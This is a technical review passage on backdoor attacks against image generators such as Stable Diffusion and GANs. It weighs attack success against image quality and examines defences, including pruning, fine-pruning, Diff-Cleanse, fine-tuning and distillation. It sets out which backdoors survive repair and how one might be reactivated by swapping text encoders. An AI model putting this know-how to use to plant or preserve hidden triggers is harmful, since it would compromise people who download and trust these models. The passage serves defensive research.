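Zhai and colleagues found that backdooring Stable Diffusion with BadT2I caused little loss of image quality. The clean model had an FID of 12.97, and the eight backdoored versions ranged from 12.75 to 13.44. Attack success rates ranged from 60.1% to 98.8%, with no consistent relation to the change in FID. The most successful attack, which added a patch to the image, also raised FID the most, by 0.47. Another patch attack succeeded almost as often, at 97.8%, but raised FID by only 0.03.

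They also compared their loss with plain training on poisoned data, which has no stealth term to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Across the settings they tried, training with the stealth term gave both a better FID and a more accurate patch, so it did not weaken the attack in this case.

Lin and colleagues got less favourable results in an independent benchmark. The table shows their results for five attacks that replace dogs with cats. They measured how much of the rest of the prompt a triggered picture preserves by having GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about details unrelated to the target, such as whether a dog "on the beach" had become a cat on a beach. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, in this case the pictures that the clean and backdoored models generate from the same ordinary prompt and the same noise. Zero means no visible change.

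| Attack | ASR, judged by GPT-4o | Other details preserved | FID, ordinary prompts | LPIPS, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 96.8% | 5.5% | 19.25 | 0.1745 |
| PaaS (textual inversion) | 88.7% | 30.3% | 18.44 | 0.0055 |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.25% | 17.67 | 0.1783 |
| PaaS (DreamBooth) | 51.3% | 60.2% | 38.25 | 0.5877 |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 82.2% | 17.95 | 0.2133 |

The two attacks that most often produce a cat also preserve the least of the prompt. This trade-off is between two properties of the triggered output, not between attack success and the quality of ordinary output. RickRolling's 5.5% also reflects the version Lin and colleagues tested, which replaces the meaning of the whole prompt. When they used RickRolling to add a style instead, it succeeded 96.3% of the time and preserved 65.9% of the details.

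BadT2I's results varied even more with the target. It succeeded 99.6% of the time when adding a patch and 91.3% when turning pictures black and white, preserving about 90% of the other details in both cases. Replacing dogs with cats succeeded only 40.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues suggest that targets are easier to add when they do not conflict with the prompt. Their explanation seems more convincing than one based on capacity, because all three attacks changed a model with the same number of weights.

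Lin and colleagues found clearer evidence of a trade-off when they tested attacks that put the trigger in the noise. They varied how much of the training set they poisoned and measured FID and the mean squared error of the triggered image.

| Share poisoned | BadDiffusion: error | FID | VillanDiffusion: error | FID | TrojDiff: error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 18.21 | 0.03 | 13.50 | 0.07 | 19.71 |
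| 30% | 0.000026 | 18.46 | 0.000016 | 13.18 | 0.07 | 19.81 |
| 50% | 0.0000045 | 19.27 | 0.0000029 | 14.43 | 0.07 | 19.68 |
| 70% | 0.0000031 | 20.95 | 0.0000021 | 15.80 | 0.07 | 19.82 |
| 90% | 0.0000025 | 26.54 | 0.0000020 | 21.36 | 0.07 | 19.28 |

With BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, higher poison rates made models reproduce the attacker's target more accurately but eventually worsened their ordinary images. Raising the rate from 10% to 30% cut BadDiffusion's error on the target about 760-fold and increased its FID by only 0.25. Most of the loss in image quality came at higher rates, where models already reproduced the target almost perfectly and more poison barely helped the attacker.

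As the poisoned share rises, the model has fewer clean examples to learn from, with only a tenth of the set left clean at 90%, so limited capacity is probably not the main cause here either. TrojDiff's quality stayed about the same throughout, and Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the attack adds poisoned examples to the dataset instead of altering existing ones.

In the benchmark's main comparison of attacks that put the trigger in the noise, Li and colleagues' invisible-trigger attack had the worst FID, 58.19, compared with 13.50 for VillanDiffusion. It also reproduced its target least accurately, with an error of 0.095. In their own tests on the same dataset, Li and colleagues measured FIDs of 11.76 and 12.86 for two versions of the attack, against 12.80 for a clean model. One likely reason for the difference is that they trained for about three days, while Lin and colleagues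 trained for nine hours, although on different hardware. When Lin and colleagues applied a defence that trains the model further, FID fell by 39.26, to about 19, and the target error did not change. The model could evidently produce much better pictures and keep the backdoor, so hiding the trigger did not require an FID as high as 58.19.

### What FID leaves out

Inception, the network used to compute FID, was trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet dataset. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) showed that Inception's features are so closely tied to ImageNet's classes that a generator can lower its FID substantially, without producing better pictures, by matching how often each class seems to appear in the real images. In one example, the generator FastGAN had an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's, but people judged its pictures to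 be worse.

In *AdvFD* (2026), adding a fixed pattern of visible noise to a generator's pictures improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56, a larger change than any that Zhai and colleagues measured for a backdoor. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes the opposite effect, in which more sampling steps made individual pictures better but FID worse. An unchanged FID is therefore weak evidence that an attack has preserved quality.

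Comparisons between families of generators are particularly doubtful. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) finds no strong correlation between human judgements and common Inception-based measures outside CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Rawat and colleagues also used. It also finds that FID favours GANs over diffusion models. Even with one model, the result depends on how the tester generates the pictures. When Lin and colleagues changed the sampler but not the weights of their BadDiffusion model, FID improved from 18.21 to 14.46, but the backdoor largely stopped working, with the target error rising from 0.02 to 0.36.

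FID also tends to come out higher when the tester uses fewer pictures, a bias that *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) names as a major drawback. Lin and colleagues used 10,000 pictures, and Li and colleagues used about 50,000 for the small photographs. This difference would account for only a small part of the gap between their results for the invisible-trigger attack.

FID also does not compare each picture with the one the clean model would have generated. In the dog-to-cat tests, BadT2I has a slightly better FID than PaaS with textual inversion (17.95 against 18.44), but its LPIPS is 0.2133 against 0.0055. BadT2I therefore visibly changed many ordinary pictures, while the other attack left them almost identical. Someone with a copy of the original model could notice the changes, although the changed pictures are not necessarily worse.

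Problems that affect only a few prompts are also easy to miss. When Zhai and colleagues used a trigger made of common words, the patch sometimes appeared in response to prompts that contained only some of them. They later stopped this by changing the training. An FID based on thousands of random captions might barely change because of such a fault, since few of the captions would contain the words, but a user whose prompt produced the patch would see it immediately.

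### From small models to large ones

Most GAN results come from images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. For StyleGAN, Rawat and colleagues reported no FID, only the 2% average change in pixel values, which could mean a slight change in brightness everywhere or serious damage to a few faces. They also warned that squared error may not be a suitable measure for large models.

A larger model has more spare weights, so hiding one extra picture might reduce its output quality even less. But it also takes longer to train, and stopping early can leave both poor ordinary pictures and an inaccurate target. This may have happened when Lin and colleagues moved from small photographs to faces of 256 by 256 pixels. With half the data poisoned, BadDiffusion had an FID of 57.43 and a target error of 0.26, while VillanDiffusion had 40.55 and 0.35. Lin and colleagues suggest that longer training might help. Li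 and colleagues got good results on both measures with faces of the same size. They trained their own attack for about 12 days and reached an FID of 11.19, compared with 12.39 for a clean model, and a target error of 0.0046.

Even two versions of the same model can give different results. Lin and colleagues repeated eight attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead of 1.5, and all eight had lower success rates. PaaS with DreamBooth fell from 51.3% to 4.4%, and BadT2I's dog-to-cat attack from 40.3% to 8.3%. RickRolling's fell only from 96.8% to 83.7%, and the two attacks that add a style lost less than two percentage points each. (BadT2I's patch attack and PaaS with textual inversion have identical success and preservation rates on version 2.0, so one pair may be a copying error.)

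Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to version 2.0's stronger generation and more diverse training data. The attack settings may also have suited version 1.5 better. Seven of the eight backdoored models followed ordinary prompts slightly better on version 2.0 than on version 1.5, while EvilEdit's did worse. Most of these attacks became less reliable on version 2.0 but did not noticeably worsen the images it produced from ordinary prompts.

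## Removing backdoors by pruning

If a backdoor occupies the spare capacity that Rawat and colleagues describe, a defender could prune the neurons it uses with little loss of normal performance. Engineers often prune networks anyway, so this defence would fit into their usual work.

The argument for it has three premises:

- The backdoor depends on a small share of the network's neurons.
- Those neurons are quiet on ordinary inputs, so a defender can find them without knowing the trigger.
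- Cutting quiet neurons leaves ordinary output intact.

In some networks, quietness guarantees that cutting is harmless. Suppose that neuron i outputs the number a_i, and that neuron j in the next layer receives it with weight w_ji. Neuron j adds up its inputs,

Σ_i w_ji · a_i

so removing neuron i changes the sum by −w_ji · a_i. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output exactly zero whenever their combined input is negative. If a_i is zero for every ordinary input, removing the neuron changes no ordinary output at all. If a_i is only small, the change also depends on the weight, and a quiet neuron with a large weight can matter.

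The defender cannot determine from the argument how many neurons to prune. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also cannot test whether the backdoor is gone, and so needs some other criterion for when to stop.

### Fine-pruning for classifiers

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) turned this argument into a defence for classifiers in *Fine-Pruning*. Earlier research had found that triggered inputs activate neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, and Liu et al. saw the same pattern in backdoored face and speech recognition networks.

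The defender runs the suspect classifier on clean examples and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole input, and a "neuron" here means the output of one filter, also called a channel. The defender then removes neurons one by one, starting with the lowest average activation, measures accuracy after each removal, and stops when accuracy falls below a preset limit.

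Liu and colleagues describe pruning in roughly three phases. The first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, so nothing changes. The second removes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, and the attack success rate (ASR) falls. The third removes neurons required for clean inputs, so accuracy drops and the defender stops.

They tested this on three backdoored networks. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A spoken-digit recogniser output the next digit up when the recording contained a certain noise, and a traffic-sign detector misread signs with a sticky note on them. Pruning until accuracy had dropped by 4% reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

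The ASR fell sharply in each network, which suggests that the backdoor depended on fairly few neurons. But it fell only after the defender had pruned 68% to 82% of the layer. The backdoor neurons were therefore more active than the many idle neurons that the defender had to prune first.

Pruning alone failed against an attacker who expected it. Liu and colleagues also built backdoors that used the same neurons as the ordinary task, with the same accuracy on clean inputs. In the face recogniser, accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning affected the backdoor. In the speech recogniser, pruning until the attack success rate fell to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the earlier backdoor. The inactivity of backdoor neurons on clean inputs is apparently a by-product of how ordinary attacks train a network, and a backdoor can work without inactive neurons.

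Fine-pruning therefore follows pruning with a short round of fine-tuning on clean data. Pruning removes the neurons that clean data never activates, which fine-tuning alone would hardly change. If the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, pruning misses it, but fine-tuning changes the weights of those neurons. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in each case.

| Network | Attacker expects pruning? | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
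|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | No | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Yes | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | No | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Yes | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | No | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Yes | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning matched or beat fine-tuning in every row, and accuracy on clean inputs never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. Fine-pruning is the better choice against both kinds of attacker, so the defender does not need to know which kind they face.

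The traffic-sign results look worse partly because of the scoring. That attacker wanted any wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues computed the ASR as 1 − A_triggered/A_clean, using the accuracies on triggered and clean images. A sticky note can make a sign harder to read even for a detector without a backdoor, which would then also have an ASR above zero. Some of the remaining 29% to 37% may therefore not come from the backdoor.

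However, the near-zero results may overstate how well fine-pruning works. Min and colleagues revived backdoors by retraining classifiers that had been repaired with leading pruning and fine-tuning methods, so fine-pruning may also suppress a backdoor without erasing it.

Liu and colleagues also caution that they tested only convolutional classifiers with ReLU neurons, and that the defence might not work on other kinds of network.

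### Four pruned GANs

Rawat and colleagues adapted the pruning step to their backdoored generators of handwritten digits. A generator has no labelled examples for measuring accuracy, so they ran each one on 10,000 random latent vectors and averaged the activations. These generators use "leaky" ReLU neurons, which output a small negative number where an ordinary ReLU would output zero. Rawat and colleagues therefore ranked neurons by absolute activation and silenced those with the smallest values first. They pruned only the output of the first dense layer, where every latent coordinate feeds into every neuron.

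They tracked target distortion and expected distortion as they pruned a larger share of the generator. Here they measured expected distortion against the same compromised generator before pruning, not the clean one. A real defender could calculate expected distortion, which requires only the downloaded model and its pruned copy, but not target distortion.

With half the activations pruned, the generators attacked with TrAIL, ReD and ReX produced ordinary digits much as before, but none reproduced the devil's face properly. Rawat and colleagues consider all three adequately defended. The generator attacked with BAAAN still produced the face almost unchanged.

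They suggest that the BAAAN generator may have had far more weights than it needed. Such a network could store the face in many neurons, and half of them might be enough to draw it. This can only be part of the explanation, because TrAIL also trained a generator of the same general design from scratch, and pruning did disrupt that backdoor. The difference might come from BAAAN's second discriminator, which rewards any output that passes for a target image, while TrAIL's loss compares the output with the target pixel by pixel. Nobody seems to have tested either idea.

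Of the three disrupted generators, TrAIL and ReD produced a distorted devil's face when given the trigger, while ReX produced a digit. Rawat and colleagues think pruning changed the ReX generator's ordinary outputs the least because ReX makes the model larger and sparser.

ReX's design suggests a more specific reason. In these experiments, ReX doubled the size of the internal layers by adding units whose combined contribution is almost zero for ordinary latent vectors. If these were also the least active units in the pruned layer, pruning half of that layer would have removed all of them and left the clean generator, which produces a digit for every latent vector. TrAIL and ReD leave no intact clean generator inside the model to recover. One test of this explanation would be to check whether the recovered digit matches the one the clean generator produces for the same vector.

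It would also mean that 50% was an especially lucky figure for ReX. A defender has no obvious reason to choose 50% over 20% or 70%. Low expected distortion shows that pruning has done little harm, but not that it has removed the backdoor. A defender who relied on it could stop at 10% with a model that generates excellent digits and still has an intact backdoor.

Rawat and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it covers one small type of generator. They also note that generators are not usually trained with dropout, which randomly turns off neurons during training and can make the network rely on them more evenly. Without dropout, the effect of removing a given neuron may be harder to predict.

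The attack on StyleGAN would probably be harder to remove by pruning. Every face passes through the layer the attack replaced, so that layer is unlikely to contain a separate group of idle neurons. Pruning the synthesis network would leave the link between trigger and stop sign in place.

### Looking for backdoor neurons in diffusion models

To find backdoor neurons, Lin and colleagues fed clean and triggered inputs to backdoored diffusion models and measured how much the size of each neuron's activation differed between the two at every denoising step.

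One model, which generated small photographs unconditionally (without a prompt), had a BadDiffusion backdoor. In its first three convolutional layers, each with 128 neurons, some neurons responded much more strongly to triggered noise than to clean noise. The difference was greatest at the start and faded over the 1,000 steps. Lin and colleagues say this may indicate a small set of backdoor neurons, as in classifiers.

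The other model was Stable Diffusion with a backdoor planted through DreamBooth. They examined its first two feed-forward layers, which process each position in the image separately and have 1,280 neurons each. The differences were fairly similar across neurons at first, but more distinct ones emerged as the 50 steps went on.

These results suggest that pruning should be easier in the unconditional model, but both patterns have other possible explanations. BadDiffusion's trigger is a visible pattern in the starting noise, and the sampler gradually removes it. Neurons in the earliest layers could respond strongly to the trigger and stop responding as it disappears, without helping to produce the target. In Stable Diffusion, a triggered prompt gradually leads to a different picture from a clean one, and two different pictures would produce different activations even in an untampered model.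 Measuring a clean model on the same pairs of inputs would help to separate these effects from the backdoor.

Also, a neuron that is much more active on triggered inputs than on clean ones could still be highly active on the clean ones, and removing it would then damage ordinary images.

Another approach is to prune sensitive neurons instead of less active ones. Adversarial neuron pruning, a defence for classifiers, searches for the small changes to a network's weights that most harm its performance, then prunes the neurons most sensitive to them. It relies on the observation that certain weight changes tend to make a backdoored classifier assign every input to the attacker's class, even without the trigger.

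The BadDiffusion paper tested the same idea on its own models by disturbing the weights and measuring how closely the output resembled the hidden target. Larger disturbances usually brought the output closer to the target, at least in some settings, so the idea has some merit for diffusion models. But the search was very unstable. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which controls the size of each change, could make the error explode, and the paper warns that this instability may have made its version of the defence ineffective. The experiment used the method to reveal the target rather than remove the backdoor, so the result is little evidence of what pruning the fragile neurons would have done.

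### Pruning with a recovered trigger

A defender who can reconstruct the trigger can identify the neurons that respond to it. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to unconditional diffusion models. It searches for a pattern that makes the model's outputs unusually alike, then uses that pattern to decide what to prune.

For each channel i, the method estimates how much the model's noise-estimation loss L depends on it:

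I(i) = Σ_k |θ_ik · ∂L/∂θ_ik|

Here θ_ik is the channel's k-th weight. The derivative says how fast the loss changes with that weight, so the product approximates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. Diff-Cleanse computes this score once on ordinary noisy images and once on noisy images with the recovered trigger mixed in. It then removes the channels with the largest value of

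I_triggered(i) − I_ordinary(i)

The defender prunes the channels that matter much more to the backdoor than to ordinary pictures, even if those channels are not inactive on ordinary pictures. The defender then fine-tunes the pruned model on pictures that the suspect model generated from ordinary noise, so the defence can work without any original training data. These pictures are suitable because a model with a well-hidden backdoor almost never produces the attacker's target from ordinary noise.

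Jiang and colleagues compared Diff-Cleanse with Diff-Pruning, an existing method for shrinking diffusion models. Diff-Pruning removes the channels that contribute least to ordinary pictures and doesn't use a trigger, so it closely follows the original argument for pruning. Both methods could eliminate the backdoors, but Diff-Pruning had to remove 5% to 13% of the channels in each layer, while Diff-Cleanse removed only 1% to 2%. The table shows how much each method raised FID after fine-tuning, as a range over the models tested with each attack.

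| Attack | Rise in FID, Diff-Pruning | Rise in FID, Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 8.03–8.37 | 3.14–3.50 |
| VillanDiffusion | 4.38–7.89 | 2.76–3.99 |
| TrojDiff | 5.51–8.49 | 2.84–4.05 |

When Diff-Pruning removed only 2% of the channels, both the ordinary pictures and the backdoor remained largely intact. The backdoor in these models does seem to depend on few channels, as the original argument assumes, since removing a small group was enough to disable it. But those were not the channels that ordinary pictures needed least, so looking for idle channels is a poor way to find them.

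Even when the recovered trigger seldom produced the target, pruning with it brought the real trigger's ASR close to zero. A rough copy can probably activate many of the same channels as the original.

Diff-Cleanse still noticeably degrades ordinary images. It raised FID by about 3 to 4 points, while none of Zhai and colleagues' BadT2I backdoors raised Stable Diffusion's FID by more than 0.47. The scores come from different models and are not strictly comparable, but the repair may well damage ordinary images more than some attacks do. One term in the fine-tuning loss limited the damage by keeping the pruned model's ordinary noise estimates close to those of the unpruned model. For one set of models with BadDiffusion backdoors, FID rose by 3.96 with this term and by 5.81 without it.

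Jiang and colleagues' measure of success may make both methods look more thorough than they are. For fixed target pictures, they counted a triggered output as a success only if its average squared difference from the target was below 0.001. A blurred or distorted target, like the devil's faces that Rawat and colleagues' pruned GANs produced, could be easy to recognise and still count as a failed attack. They also chose the smallest amount of pruning that eliminated each backdoor, but a defender who does not have the real trigger cannot be sure when the backdoor is gone. This matters less for Diff-Cleanse, because pruning 1% to 2% was enough for every model they tested, so a defender could prune 2%.

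Jiang and colleagues also found that backdoors tended to return during fine-tuning after unstructured pruning, which sets individual weights to zero, but not after structured pruning, which removes whole channels. One likely reason is that further training can make a zeroed weight nonzero again, unless the defender holds it at zero, but cannot restore a deleted channel. Jiang and colleagues class fine-pruning as unstructured, although Liu and colleagues removed whole channels. If the distinction is important, "pruned by 10%" can describe quite different changes to a model in different papers.

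### A backdoor that outlasts image quality

Pruning has been less effective on text-to-image models. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tests it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a backdoor triggered by a particular combination of subject, action, object and scene, in any wording. The table shows the results as the pruned share increased, with the last two columns covering ordinary prompts.

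| Share pruned | ASR | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25.32 | 23.83 |
| 10% | 98% | 24.49 | 27.06 |
| 20% | 100% | 24.13 | 27.16 |
| 30% | 97% | 23.23 | 27.26 |
| 40% | 63% | 21.89 | 29.52 |
| 50% | 0% | 17.36 | 47.53 |
| 60% | 0% | 18.40 | 45.10 |
| 70% | 0% | 20.58 | 35.46 |
| 80% | 0% | 20.35 | 40.33 |
| 90% | 0% | 16.42 | 64.48 |

An untampered model in the same tests had a CLIP score of 26.44 and an FID of 24.49. Pruning 30% of the model made ordinary pictures worse but hardly affected the backdoor. The ASR reached zero only at 50%, where FID was twice its original value and pictures matched their prompts much less closely. The model may have failed to draw the target at that point for the same reason it failed to draw other things. If so, an ASR of zero is poor evidence that pruning removed the backdoor in particular.

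FID improved from 47.53 to 35.46 as the pruned share rose from 50% to 70%, although removing more of a network should not normally improve it. The individual values are probably noisy, so small differences between rows mean little, but the difference between 30% and 50% is too large for noise to explain.

Much of this resistance may come from the type of attack. The attack edits cross-attention, which every prompt passes through. Ordinary prompts therefore activate the altered parts, so a defender who looks for inactive neurons will find little. EvilEdit changes only a small part of the network, but ordinary prompts constantly use that part too.

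The paper tests pruning and fine-tuning separately, but the best results for classifiers came from combining them. Fine-tuning after 50% pruning might restore much of the lost quality, and would show whether the backdoor also returned. A comparison with Diff-Cleanse would also be useful, but that method searches for a pattern in the starting noise, and here the trigger is in the meaning of the text.

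The defender also has to prune the right component. Cutting neurons from the denoiser, for example, would leave RickRolling's altered text encoder untouched.

Pruning an untrusted model is not always a safe precaution either, since researchers have shown that pruning can itself activate a hidden behaviour.

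## Removing backdoors from image generators by fine-tuning and distillation

Many users fine-tune a downloaded image generator to teach it a style or a subject. If ordinary fine-tuning removed backdoors, many of them would disappear without anyone looking for them. In Liu and colleagues' tests on classifiers, fine-tuning alone cut the attack success rate (ASR) to zero in a face recogniser but barely lowered it in a traffic-sign detector.

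### The forgetting argument

The case for fine-tuning as a defence has two premises:

- Neural networks lose abilities that later training does not rehearse.
- Clean data never rehearses the response to the trigger.

If the two premises together are enough, a backdoor should fade during any further training on clean data, even when the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target.

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described "catastrophic interference", in which a network that learns a second task forgets the first because both use the same weights. Researchers now usually call this catastrophic forgetting, and Rawat and colleagues propose using it to clean a suspect generator. The defender would keep training the generator to reproduce its own outputs on ordinary latent vectors, and its response to the trigger should weaken. The method assumes that the attack is stealthy, since otherwise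 this would also train the generator on some target outputs.

Fine-tuning on clean data may leave the backdoor in place. If clean data never activates the parts of the network that connect the trigger to the target, training on it may barely change those parts.

The arithmetic of a single layer makes this more precise. Suppose the layer multiplies an input vector c by a matrix W. One step of plain gradient descent on clean inputs c₁, …, c_n changes W by

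ΔW = −η · Σ_i δ_i c_iᵀ

where η is the learning rate and δ_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output for example i. If c* is the layer's input when the trigger is present, its response to the trigger changes by

ΔW · c* = −η · Σ_i δ_i (c_i · c*)

This change is small if the learning rate is low, if the model already does well on the clean data (so the δ_i are small or cancel out), or if the clean inputs overlap little with the trigger (so c_i · c* is close to zero). The changes add up over many steps, so the length of training matters too. The same quantities matter in real networks, although these have many layers and most training software rescales the steps.

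A backdoored model could easily meet the last two conditions. If the attacker has achieved the stealth aim, the model already performs well on ordinary inputs. The inputs to a GAN's first layer are latent vectors, and two random vectors with 100 coordinates are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.1 in magnitude and equally likely to be positive or negative. In text-to-image models, a triggered prompt usually contains many ordinary words, so it overlaps more with clean prompts, and fine-tuning has a better chance of disturbing the backdoor.

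Rawat and colleagues' proposal faces an extreme form of this problem. Suppose the defender trains a copy G′, which starts with the suspect generator's own weights, to minimise

E[‖G′(Z) − G*(Z)‖²], with Z ~ P_sample

If a defender fine-tunes a copy of the generator to match the original's outputs, the two start out identical, so the loss and its gradient are zero and training changes nothing. The defender could continue training with the original GAN loss, but that requires training data and a discriminator, which someone who downloaded only the generator may not have. Rawat and colleagues tested distillation into a new network, which avoids the zero gradient, but they did not test fine-tuning.

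### BadT2I after 10,000 more steps

Zhai and colleagues tested the forgetting argument most directly, using their own BadT2I backdoor. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 4,000 steps to add a small landscape picture to the corner of an image when the prompt began with the trigger. They then fine-tuned this model in three ways on captioned pictures from LAION-Aesthetics. They measured the backdoor by the mean squared difference between the corner of each triggered image and the target picture.

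| Captions used in fine-tuning | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Ordinary captions | Still present after 10,000 steps, with an error of 0.068 |
| Trigger inserted at random positions | Gradually weakened |
| Trigger inserted at the start, as in the attack | Quickly disappeared, with the error rising to a clean model's level |

In the second and third versions, they inserted the trigger into captions with a probability of 20% or 50% and left the images unchanged.

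An error of 0.068 is hard to judge on its own, though Zhai and colleagues call it low. Its square root is 0.26, which is about a quarter of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about an eighth if they run from −1 to 1. Comparison with the third version is more informative, because it shows how the error changes when the backdoor does disappear.

The result is evidence against the first premise as a general rule. The backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning that ran for two and a half times as many steps as the attack and included no examples of the backdoor. The second premise was true, but the trigger's absence from the training data seems to have protected the backdoor. It weakened only when the data paired the trigger with ordinary pictures.

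The single-layer formula suggests why. When a caption contains the trigger in its original position, c_i is close to c*, so the overlap is large. The error is also large, because the model predicts a patch that the picture does not contain. Training on such an example therefore directly counteracts the backdoor, while training on an ordinary caption affects it only incidentally.

Random insertion may have worked more slowly because few triggers landed at the start of the caption. A ten-word caption has eleven possible positions, so only about one insertion in eleven would land there. These few cases could account for the whole decline, or the model may have generalised from other positions. Either way, a defender would need to know the trigger and preferably its position. Zhai and colleagues suggest recovering both as a possible defence.

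The third version resembles the classifier repair that passed Min and colleagues' relearning test. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, that repair often left other triggers working. Zhai and colleagues tested only the original trigger, so their result does not rule out that other triggers still work.

The backdoor probably survived ordinary fine-tuning partly because Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned on the same dataset they had used for the attack. The attack's stealth term had already kept the model close to a clean one on ordinary captions from that dataset, so the model had little left to learn from them. Fine-tuning on medical scans or comic strips would probably change the weights more.

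Larger changes do not necessarily remove a backdoor, though. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, further training greatly improved the invisible-trigger model's ordinary pictures but left its backdoor intact.

### Distilling four backdoored GANs

In distillation, a student that starts with new weights has no backdoor at first and can acquire one only from the teacher's outputs. Rawat and colleagues tested this with their four backdoored generators of handwritten digits. Each student had as many weights as its teacher, and training reduced the squared difference between the two models' outputs.

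| Attack on the teacher | Target distortion, teacher | Target distortion, student | Expected distortion, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrAIL | 0.156 | 979.8 | 12.2 |
| BAAAN | 0.143 | 1,417.7 | 14.4 |
| ReD | 0.008 | 2,304.1 | 17.5 |
| ReX | 0.407 | 2,314.3 | 24.1 |

The teachers' figures are averages over five triggers. Rawat and colleagues do not say which generator they compared the students with to compute expected distortion. It is probably the backdoored teacher, because TrAIL and BAAAN train a generator from scratch, so there is no clean original for comparison.

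None of the students reproduced the devil's face accurately. As with pruning, though, a high target distortion could come from either an ordinary digit or a badly distorted face.

Another experiment by Rawat and colleagues gives a rough way to tell these cases apart, though they do not make the comparison themselves. They drew a million images from an untampered digit generator, and the one closest to the devil's face was at a squared distance of 1,820.4. When given the trigger, the ReD and ReX students produced images further from the face than that, as a clean generator would. The TrAIL and BAAAN students produced images closer to the face than any of the million, so their response to the trigger was probably still abnormal.

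However, squared distance is a crude measure of resemblance, because a grey smudge can be closer to the target than a sharp digit without looking anything like a face. The comparison is therefore only suggestive. A better test would give the same latent vector to several students distilled from clean teachers and measure how far their outputs are from the target.

Rawat and colleagues also consider TrAIL and BAAAN the hardest attacks to remove, and find this unsurprising because both change the original training process. TrAIL may also be hard to remove because the student copied part of the backdoor from the teacher's ordinary outputs. Among a million of these outputs, the closest to the devil's face was at a distance of 882.0, less than half the clean generator's figure, so the backdoor had apparently affected some of them. But such outputs may be too rare to matter, and the explanation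 does not work for BAAAN, whose closest ordinary output was at 1,824.3, almost the same distance as for the clean generator.

The students were also imperfect copies. The ReD student's expected distortion was 17.5, about 160 times the 0.11 between the ReD teacher and its clean original. If the teacher is the reference, the repair changed ordinary digits far more than the attack did. This does not necessarily make the digits worse, and the students' FID would help show whether it did.

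Rawat and colleagues describe the method as moderately successful. They leave open whether squared error would work as a distillation loss for larger generators. For example, a student model could achieve a fairly low squared error on a detailed photograph by producing a slightly blurred copy.

### Fine-tuning the text encoder

The BadT2I experiment tested only one attack. In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five attacks under the same fine-tuning, including their own, IBA, which alters the text encoder and uses a sentence structure as the trigger. They fine-tuned the text encoder of each backdoored Stable Diffusion 1.4 model on captioned photographs from the COCO dataset, using 16 examples per step.

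| Attack | Part the attack changed | ASR before | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | Text encoder | 97.25% | 96.25% | 94.50% | 93.75% |
| IBA | Text encoder | 97.50% | 96.25% | 89.50% | 85.50% |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser | 99.50% | 98.50% | 96.00% | 71.25% |
| EvilEdit | Denoiser | 75.75% | 65.75% | 34.75% | 12.25% |
| BadT2I | Denoiser | 65.50% | 64.00% | 12.00% | 12.00% |

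The fine-tuning changed the text encoder but not the denoiser's weights. Surprisingly, the backdoors in the text encoder survived best, and those in the denoiser weakened the most.

One explanation is that a backdoored denoiser responds to the vectors that the original encoder produced for the trigger. Fine-tuning the encoder changes those vectors, so the denoiser may no longer respond to them. If so, the backdoor is still in the denoiser's weights, and putting the original encoder back would reactivate it. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but people often assemble image generators from separately downloaded parts, so someone could pair the fine-tuned model's denoiser with a standard encoder and get a working backdoor.

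BadT2I fell to 12% in Zhang and colleagues' test but persisted in Zhai and colleagues' experiment, and the two tests had little in common. Zhang and colleagues used a version that replaces one object with another, while Zhai and colleagues used one that adds a patch. The fine-tuning data and the measures of success also differed. Zhai and colleagues presumably fine-tuned the denoiser, since their attack trains that part, so the encoder's vectors for the trigger would not have changed. This could account for much of the difference in results, so "BadT2I survives fine-tuning" is too broad a conclusion.

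BadT2I's ASR was 12% after both 100 and 500 steps, and EvilEdit's ended at almost the same level. The test may also detect the target in about 12% of pictures from a clean model. If so, both backdoors had stopped working completely, and further fine-tuning could not have lowered the figures.

A researcher who stopped testing VillanDiffusion after 100 steps would have called the backdoor robust, because its ASR had fallen by only 3.5 percentage points. It fell by almost 25 more over the next 400 steps, to 71.25%. The ASR was still falling between the last two measurements, so it would probably have dropped further in a longer test.

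Five hundred steps of 16 examples is 8,000 examples, not a long fine-tuning run. But Zhang and colleagues do not give the learning rate, and a few steps at a high rate can change a model more than many steps at a low one. EvilEdit's ASR fell ten percentage points after only 160 examples, so either the rate was high or this backdoor is unusually easy to weaken. Zhang and colleagues also do not report image quality after fine-tuning. The fall in ASR would be less useful to a defender if the encoder also became much worse at representing ordinary prompts.

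### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

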